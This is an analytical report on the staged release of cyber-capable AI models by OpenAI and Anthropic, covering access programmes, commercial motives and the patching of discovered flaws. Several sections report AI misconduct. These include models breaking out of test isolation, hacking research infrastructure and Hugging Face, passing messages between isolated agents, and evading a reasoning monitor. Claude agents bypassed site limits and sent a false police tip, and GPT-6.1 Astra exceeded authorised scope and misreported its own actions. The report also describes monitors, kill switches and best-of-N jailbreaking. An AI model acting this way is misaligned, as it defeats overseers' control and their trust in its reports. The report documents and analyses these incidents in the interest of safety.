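In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In tests by Irregular, an outside testing company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with Sol's 34, although none of its attacks succeeded against the company's fully hardened targets. On another Irregular test, of long hacking tasks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. Sol's preview had opened only about ten weeks earlier. Such a large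 improvement in so short a time makes iterative deployment harder, because it leaves little time to learn from one model before the next is released.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The added layers included:

- more training against jailbreaks, after which Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol;
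- a stricter refusal policy for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, covering most dual-use security work;
- a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions, looks for steps the user did not authorise, and can pause the task.

These came on top of OpenAI's existing classifiers. The new monitor has a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra sometimes evaded such monitoring in tests where OpenAI told it to.

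OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. The company promised to extend access "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and developers (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). By 8 September, Amazon's cloud customers could also use the model (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

The first Daybreak organisations had five days of early access to Astra, which is too short to repair much software, and they got it with its full production safeguards. At best, this helped catch last-minute faults. OpenAI also staged access by capability, which mattered more. It reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers and said that Blue users would get access to it later.

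In November, Red customers were still the only ones who got fewer refusals from Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so an independent researcher who had passed every check still met the standard refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models. The best models that researcher could use with relaxed rules were GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI was even more selective with GPT-6 Cyber, a security model built on Astra and also rated Critical. In OpenAI's tests, it wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). On 5 November, OpenAI gave it to a select group of Red customers, with the rest to follow. Shao attributed the limit to fears of misuse (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*,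 2026).

So OpenAI also chooses who gets access first when a model is dangerous enough. Anthropic had moved toward wider access a month earlier by letting defenders apply for Mythos. The two companies now disagree much less than in April, and mostly about how much capability an ordinary verified person should get. OpenAI's case for wide access is most convincing for models a step or so behind the frontier, where attackers have decent alternatives and a mistaken approval does less harm.

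### How the checks can fail

A bigger programme will let in more of the wrong people even if its checks are just as good. Suppose one approved account in a thousand belongs to a criminal. A programme with 50 accounts would probably have none, and one with 5,000 would have about five. Five may be tolerable in Blue, which still blocks most advanced attacks. Five would be hard to tolerate with GPT-6 Cyber, because an exploit from just one account can do extensive damage if it targets a widely used system.

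Some criminals will get access by buying accounts that have already passed identity checks. Infostealers, a site that covers password-stealing software, describes an established market in such accounts. It also reports more than 30,000 stolen corporate logins related to OpenAI, using data from the security company Hudson Rock. Few of those logins are likely to include Daybreak access, so the number is a better guide to the general supply of stolen accounts than to the supply for this programme.

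OpenAI's hardware keys are a sensible response, because a thief who has only a password cannot sign in. Individuals with Daybreak accounts had until 1 October to get a key. But a key does not necessarily stop criminals from stealing the cookies of people who are already signed in, a kind of theft that Infostealers reports for Anthropic's Claude. The May rules were looser for organisations, which could attest that their own login systems resisted phishing.

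Insiders are harder to stop because their identity is genuine. An employee of an approved security firm can point the model at a system that no client asked the firm to test, and the model usually can't check who owns that system. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists both stolen identities and use beyond the approved scope as threats. OpenAI's defences are legal promises, limits on approved uses, and monitoring that can lead to a ban. A verified name makes an abuser easier to trace, which should deter some people. OpenAI's announcements of the programme don't include the number of verified users caught abusing the model, so it is difficult to judge how well this works.

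There is more evidence of the opposite mistake, refusing a real defender. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Even security researchers with GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals, and the 57.3% in OpenAI's test suggests they had a point. Astra then launched with exploit creation blocked, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. With standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits. Under Blue rules it completed 92% in OpenAI's tests, but Blue users did not yet have access to it under those rules.

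OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and will disrupt some valuable defensive work. It sometimes prompts a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which helps a professional with an employer and the right documents. But a volunteer maintainer may be under 18, unwilling to give a real name, or living in a country that OpenAI treats as high-risk. Some of the small projects that justify wide access depend on such volunteers.

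## The case that limited release serves the seller

Anthropic and OpenAI both present limited release as a security measure. It can also be a good way to sell an expensive product, and a sceptic can explain much of what happened in 2026 without mentioning safety. The commercial explanation has four versions, which predict different behaviour.

| Mechanism | How it pays | What to expect if it is the main motive |
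|---|---|---|
| Publicity from scarcity | People want what they can't have, and investors notice | Famous partners, large claims that outsiders can't check, general sale while interest is high |
| Rationing computing capacity | Scarce chips serve the customers who pay most for them | Limits on the models that cost most to run, which end when chips arrive or costs fall |
| Charging eager customers more | Those who value early use most pay before the price drops | A high first price, later cuts, and a premium for the least restricted version |
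| Tying customers and partners | Companies that build their work around a model find it hard to leave | Preference for large customers and cloud companies, with contracts or products that hold them |

### Publicity

Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that the project was "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He considered it successful because many reporters had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

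The attention was valuable to Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) quoted Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, who said that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who often decide whether a large company may use a product. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available just over a week after confidentially filing for the share sale, though its head of product management for research told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was based on confidence in the safeguards.

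Schneier's more serious complaint was about evidence. The security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. In June, Schneier (2026) denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and noted that almost none of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic would not release the details, so readers had to take its word.

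Some of that secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched. But Anthropic could have let an independent auditor check a random sample in confidence, at little risk. The same lack of data weakens Schneier's own claim about Mythos. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, so Aisle's result doesn't show that the older models would have found the flaws on their own. The result does fit Epoch AI's view that Mythos's clearest advance was in writing exploits.

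Schneier also accepted in April that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and that the people panicking were right about the problem. A frightening product gets more attention if the fear is justified. Glasswing's publicity value is therefore well established, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would otherwise have released the model to everyone.

### Scarce chips

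Computing capacity used for one customer is unavailable to others, and the business newsletter Stratechery based its commercial reading of Mythos on this opportunity cost. Its April article, *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, argued that Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and that offering Mythos to subscribers who pay a flat fee would make the shortage much worse. The newsletter still supported using the model to fix flaws before attackers found them.

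Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a flat $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of Claude use. A company with too few chips would rather use them to serve customers who pay for every token.

The best evidence that a lack of computing capacity limited the release of Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public, the company called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Anthropic wrote the draft before it had a restricted release to defend. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared the company's worries about misuse but told Nolan that Anthropic probably also lacked the chips to offer the model widely.

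The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations in Glasswing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. David Sacks, an adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and feared that new users would slow the government's own work with Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that they also had security concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). A week later, *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) noted that the company still gave safety as its only reason for limiting access.

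The denial may be accurate about adding 70 more companies but still misleading about a public release, which would have needed far more chips. The request to expand also counts against the publicity theory, since a company using scarcity to attract attention would have had little reason to more than double the number of users.

By June Anthropic was openly rationing access. When it launched Fable 5, it gave full access to API customers and businesses that pay by use. Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and businesses that pay per employee, would get the model at no extra charge only until 22 June, and would have to buy usage credits from 23 June. Anthropic promised to extend the free period if capacity allowed, and to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions once it had enough capacity.

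A shortage of chips probably helped delay a general release in April, and it determined which customers could use Fable 5 without paying extra. But it can't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public, since Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 and should cost about the same to run.

### Prices

Anthropic charges separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The last column below gives the cost of a sample job in which the model reads a million tokens of code and writes 200,000.

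| Model | Who could use it at launch | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All customers | $5 | $25 | $10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing participants | $25 | $125 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | All customers | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 | $16 |

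The price of a Mythos model fell by 68% from the preview to version 5.2. The company may have charged eager customers more at first, as publishers do when they release a hardback before the paperback. It may also have made an expensive model cheaper to run, as the leaked draft had said it must.

Two other facts count against high early prices as the motive. Glasswing's $100 million in credits, shared evenly among the first 50 organisations, would give each up to $2 million, enough for 40,000 of the sample jobs. Anthropic also set the same price for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, although security teams would presumably have paid extra for a model that didn't keep refusing their work. However, Anthropic says a faster mode of Mythos 5.2 costs twice the standard price.

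A limited release could also protect prices by hindering distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such collection is much harder when the seller knows every customer, so Stratechery counted hindering distillation as another commercial reason to keep Mythos closed. But this motive can't have been decisive for long, because nine weeks later Anthropic offered the same class of model to the public. To protect that model against copying, it used a classifier that passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8.

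### Tying customers and partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing at the start, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. Early use lets a partner's engineers learn the model and build procedures around it, and the free credits make this cheap. FIS, which supplies software to banks, tested Anthropic's models on its own systems through Glasswing and later described its use of another Anthropic service as an expansion of that work.

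The ties are loose, however. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that under the terms disclosed in the filing for Anthropic's share sale, customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to pay for billions of dollars of computing. Amazon had early access, had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and had committed up to $25 billion more. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers still told the White House about a weakness they had found in Fable 5's safeguards.

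A product can keep customers better than a contract can. In June Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would increasingly offer its models' abilities through specialized work tools while restricting the API, and that it would justify both on safety grounds. Claude Security, the code-scanning tool, fits the prediction about tools, but the opening of direct Mythos access to applicants in October goes against the prediction about the API. These decisions could win business whether or not Anthropic intended them to.

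### Why businesses come first anyway

Even the maker of a harmless model would have good reasons to start with business customers. The seller knows who they are and has a contract with them, so it can limit what they do with an unfinished product and agree in advance who bears the cost if it fails. These customers can afford to pay by the token. Many can also try new software safely. An administrator can turn on a model for one team only, and Anthropic has offered to set up a separate test organisation for customers who don't want to change their main one.

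Businesses are also more likely to notice faults and report them, because they have engineers and tasks with known answers. Before the launch of Fable 5, the payments company Stripe used it to convert a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that Stripe estimated would have taken a team more than two months. IMC, a trading firm, ran the model through its own tests of trading analysis. Anthropic published these results in its launch announcement, so they are better evidence that early customers test thoroughly than that those customers found few problems. Favourable results from well-known companies are also useful advertising.

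So when a developer serves businesses before consumers, the order alone says nothing about whether safety was a reason.

### When a safeguard costs sales

The motives are easier to separate when they conflict. Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their requests or the model's answers. On 9 June it began requiring 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, on every cloud platform that sells them. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data. But the rule overrode business customers' negotiated agreements and gave them no way to opt out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned.

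The safety reason is strong, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A spy might split an operation into innocent-looking steps across several accounts. Software that checks each request and then deletes it will miss both. Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that employees can read the stored data only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged it, and that a log they can't alter records each time they do.

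Many banks, hospitals and law firms found the requirement difficult to accept because they often work under rules about who may hold or see their data. Stratechery suspected a commercial purpose, because records of real work are very valuable for training, and expected Anthropic to start using them if customers tolerated the policy. Anthropic said it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would.

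It changed course in less than three months, after what CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as pushback from businesses. OpenAI had meanwhile begun testing a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out its replacement, which it designed with more than 100 customers:

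- The customer can store the records in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys.
- Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of misuse or stolen logins.
- Warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.
- Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage.

This design undercuts the suspicion about training, because Anthropic gave up custody of the records. It also weakens safety, because the warning goes to the customer's security team even if the people misusing the model run that team.

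The interim arrangement is harder to defend. Anthropic had just explained that effective detection requires stored data, yet it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. It later made a similar exception for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for eligible security customers who already had zero retention, though these customers had at least passed its checks. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the timing, since the safety argument for retention had not changed.

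The original rule seems to have lost Anthropic some business. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls that weak by the company's standards and lists the retention problem among the causes, along with unpopular Opus models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed, but a seller interested only in revenue would hardly have imposed the rule on its most profitable kind of customer.

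### What withholding cost Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument in October, after a critic accused the company of caring only about winning the race to superintelligence. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back four months for safety and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February and gave up much of its lead over competitors by waiting until June to release one to the public.

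Four months is a long time in this industry, so the lost lead was probably a real sacrifice, but it is less certain that Anthropic lost revenue. If its chips were already in full use, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion in early April to $47 billion in June, while Mythos was still closed to most customers, according to Nolan and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Some of the four months would also have gone on ordinary testing, regardless of the model's dangers.

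A company that profits from a limited release may still have chosen it for safety reasons. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Stratechery concluded that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, and found this more worrying than cynicism because people sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

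Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that secretly made it less useful to anyone building a competing frontier model. Anthropic's stated reason was that other developers might build dangerous systems without adequate protections. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The policy slowed a technology that Anthropic considers dangerous and also hindered its competitors, so no one can tell from the policy alone which purpose mattered more.

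Dated internal records could show whether computing capacity or safety delayed the launch. They would point to capacity if Anthropic's safeguards had passed their tests in April and the launch then waited for chips, and to safety if chips were available but the safeguards kept failing. The list of applicants turned away from Mythos would help too, especially if it included customers who would have paid well and posed little risk of helping a competitor. Anthropic's behaviour once it has plenty of computing capacity would also be useful evidence, because a company that was mainly rationing chips would then have no reason to keep vetting its customers.

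## The case that limits at release come too late or exclude the wrong people

By the time a developer chooses its first outside users, its own staff and systems have often worked with the model for months. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Some critics therefore argue that limits at release come too late to prevent the most serious harm. Others argue that the limits exclude people who need the model as much as the chosen companies do. The first group wants tighter control before release and the second wants wider access, so satisfying one can make things worse for the other.

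### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the models could write files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service to reach the internet and as a message board between agents (models working on tasks with tools) that OpenAI had tried to isolate from each other.

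A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the break-in, so no choice of first customers could have prevented it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models got into real organisations' systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already covers risks that arise before release. It requires safeguards for a model rated High before it goes to customers, and for one rated Critical during development as well, "irrespective of deployment plans". On 7 August the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the hacking abilities of the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*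 (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

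The company also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. After a serious alert, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

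The new system faced a real incident on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task found a gap in the settings of its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Either the alert did not count as serious or staff missed the 30-minute target. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

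It has also built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would make little difference if most of the delay in September came from people deciding what to do.

Anthropic's incidents were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

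- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 once sent a police department a homicide tip, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description". Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so the false tip is better evidence against testing agents on live websites than against keeping powerful models in-house. Anthropic drew much the same lesson and cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's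 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

Some of these accidents look preventable with better engineering. Anthropic searched the records of recent tests of unreleased models and found no model that had broken out of its standard sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs such tests. It did find models that had exploited sandboxes staff had set up wrongly, though without compromising anything outside them. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

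### Staff as the first users

OpenAI now treats its own employees as an early group of users. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. The company must review the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage. In the table below, alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main protections |
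|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No internet connection during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for their ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | A much wider range of tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

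Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade security restrictions. It also replays recorded sessions from its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model would have behaved. It then monitors all staff use and reviews the resulting alerts before releasing its most capable models to the public. Internal deployment therefore has the main features of a limited preview, with a small group of known users whose experience informs the next decision.

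Employees are in some ways riskier first users than customers. A model's mistake at a bank may damage that bank, but a model with access to OpenAI's infrastructure could damage the systems that run and monitor every other OpenAI model. Developers also run models internally on a scale that few early customers could match. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

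OpenAI has tested whether better monitoring would have caught past misbehaviour by its staff's agents. It replayed a few internal tasks in which a model had taken unwanted actions, and with new safeguards it caught considerably more of them. The actions it still missed counted as low-severity, including an unsuccessful attempt, for no good reason, to log in to other employees' computing environments. The test was small, and the login attempt would look more serious if it had worked.

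The reviews have stopped at least one release. OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but confirmed in late September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within what a user had authorised, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done.

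Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but objected that a private company had made the decision. The decision also protects only the public, because cancelling a release does not by itself stop the developer's staff from using the model. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its actions is at least as worrying when the developer's staff use it.

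OpenAI has begun to involve outsiders before release. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that aviation requires, as an aspiration. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, agrees that risks now emerge during development. But in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help companies set standards and said it did not seek to impose them.

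### Keeping the best models inside

If release is the dangerous step, a developer could avoid the danger by never releasing its strongest models. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were debating this by November. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their best internal models, which were far more powerful than anything on sale. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

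Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. The accidents of 2026 support this. Keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but does not stop it from breaking out during a test. Withholding a model may also make some faults harder to find, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both learned a lot from what outsiders did with their models.

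Keeping a model internal permanently would also concentrate its benefits. One idea is to sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on a frontier model without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's code-scanning tool already works this way. The developer would decide which kinds of help customers got from the model, and its own staff would have a far better tool than anyone else.

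### Who gets left out

In April, OpenAI was the most prominent critic of selective access. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* reports that the company was wary of having too much influence over which industries took part in its own programme. OpenAI had an interest in criticising a competitor and later became more selective itself, but neither fact makes the objection wrong.

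Excluding small firms from early access matters least for shared software, which was Project Glasswing's original focus, and matters more as developers admit companies to protect their own systems. A small hospital benefits from any repair to the Linux kernel, but not when a large bank repairs its private payment software. The hospital may even become a more attractive target, because attackers who find big banks harder to enter will look for easier victims.

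Early access can also give a company a commercial advantage. A security firm with access to a Mythos model can offer clients tests that excluded competitors cannot match, and its engineers get months of practice with the model. This advantage would be easier to justify if it lasted only as long as the security problem, but customers may stay with the firm long after everyone has the model.

The developers have responded mostly with money and free services, such as Anthropic's scans for open-source projects and OpenAI's subsidised access. These measures address the complaint about cost well, and a volunteer with little time may find a free scan more useful than access to the model. They do not help a maintainer who wants to investigate a flaw independently but cannot pass the identity checks.

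Independent researchers need access to verify what developers say about their models, including the claims that justify a limited release. OpenAI's embedded assessors do some of this work, but OpenAI selected them, and the arrangement gives no access to a sceptical academic outside the four organisations.

The gap between countries is even wider. Glasswing's expansion in June reached organisations in more than 15 countries, while the United Nations has 193 members. A power company in a country the expansion did not reach depends on the same kinds of software but probably has less money and fewer specialists to defend it.

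### The argument for open weights

Publishing a model's weights would remove the developer's power to choose who can use it. A ministry or a small company could run the model and keep its data on its own machines, and adapt the model to a local language. Researchers could examine it without permission. Nobody could later cut them off, as Anthropic did to Fable 5's users when it suspended the model. Advocates of openness also share Solaiman's worry about the concentration of power.

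Weights alone would not close the gap, however. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, points out that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computing power and expertise it needs are concentrated elsewhere. No AI system had yet been certified as a digital public good, though open software and data had. In another foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, say that requiring full openness, including of weights and training data, may introduce risks of misuse.

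The main difficulty is still that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests went badly, but it couldn't have done so if it had already published them. Waiting is more flexible, because a developer that withholds weights now can still publish them later.

Delaying release still disadvantages everyone without access, and it is harder to justify once equally capable weights are available elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to publish the weights of older models after defenders have had time to prepare and competitors offer similar abilities, and OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2. But it would leave people outside the chosen group with an older model just when the newest one creates the greatest need for defence.

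### What more steps can and cannot fix

Developers can answer much of the criticism about timing by starting staged release earlier. They can require a review before staff use a model, admit outside assessors at that point, and give the model access to internal systems gradually. These steps cannot replace secure training, because an agent could escape during training, before there are any users to vet. They also don't address the demand that training stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found that both companies were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

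Wider stages of release can include more small firms, maintainers and countries, provided the developer pays for their access and accepts more than one way of proving who they are. Those admitted first will still have an advantage until the next group gets access. No hosted programme can satisfy people who want a model that its developer cannot monitor, change or withdraw, because staged release is reversible only if the developer keeps those powers.

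## Do defenders use the extra time?

The useful part of defenders' head start is the time before attackers gain a similar ability, minus the time defenders need to find a flaw, verify it, write a patch and install it. If the result is negative, attackers get a model that could find the flaw before it is fixed.

### The timing of one flaw

Suppose a Glasswing partner used Mythos Preview to find a software flaw and reported it to the maintainer on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. The 90 days would have ended on 6 July, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. For the 27 days in between, the flaw could still have been unpatched while any customer could use a model about as capable as Mythos Preview.

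This overlap was less dangerous than the dates suggest, because Fable 5's classifiers passed security work to a weaker model. An attacker would have needed a jailbreak to use Fable 5's own security abilities. Even a jailbreak was impossible for part of the overlap, because the US government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended in June and access did not return until July, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The launch of Fable 5 therefore ended the defenders' head start only to the extent that its safeguards failed.

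Most repairs also need much less than 90 days. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A maintainer told of a flaw on 7 April and working at that pace would have had a patch by 21 April, leaving users seven weeks to install it before Fable 5 arrived. This timeline doesn't hold when a flaw waits months for someone to look at it.

### Glasswing's first results

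Partners mostly scanned their own software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and brought in six security research firms to check what the model found.

By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. That is an average of about 200 each. Cloudflare, a network company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. These are the partners' own counts, and outsiders can't check them while the details are secret.

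Anthropic published more about the open-source work. The table follows the flaws that Mythos Preview itself rated high or critical.

| Step, as of 22 May | Flaws | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 | |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | Reviewers had reached only 28% of the list |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 165 were false alarms |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 493 were real but less serious |
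| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Reports take time to write, and some maintainers asked for fewer |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers were overloaded, and many reports were recent |

The 530 flaws include 175 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers who had asked for unchecked reports, so they are not strictly a subset of the 1,094.

The checks are meant to catch false alarms and overrated flaws, so finding some is no cause for concern, and a rate of 90.6% real flaws is high. The delays came from the other steps. For each flaw, a reviewer has to reproduce the problem, grade it again, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Reviewers had not yet started on 72% of the serious candidates, and another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports from elsewhere.

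Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches. Anthropic had given three reasons: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing them had too much work. If the first reason had been the main one, far more of the flaws should have had patches by 20 August, when the window had closed for every flaw reported by 22 May.

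Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws with it. A company that scans its own code can assign an engineer to a flaw the same day, while an outsider who finds one in an open-source project has to report it to a volunteer and wait. Anthropic has seen the same pattern in its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) compares that total with 629 patches in open-source projects. "Security issues" is a looser category than vulnerabilities, so the real difference is probably smaller.

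Claude Security was then running on Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so much of that spring's repair work did not depend on early access.

### The queue by November

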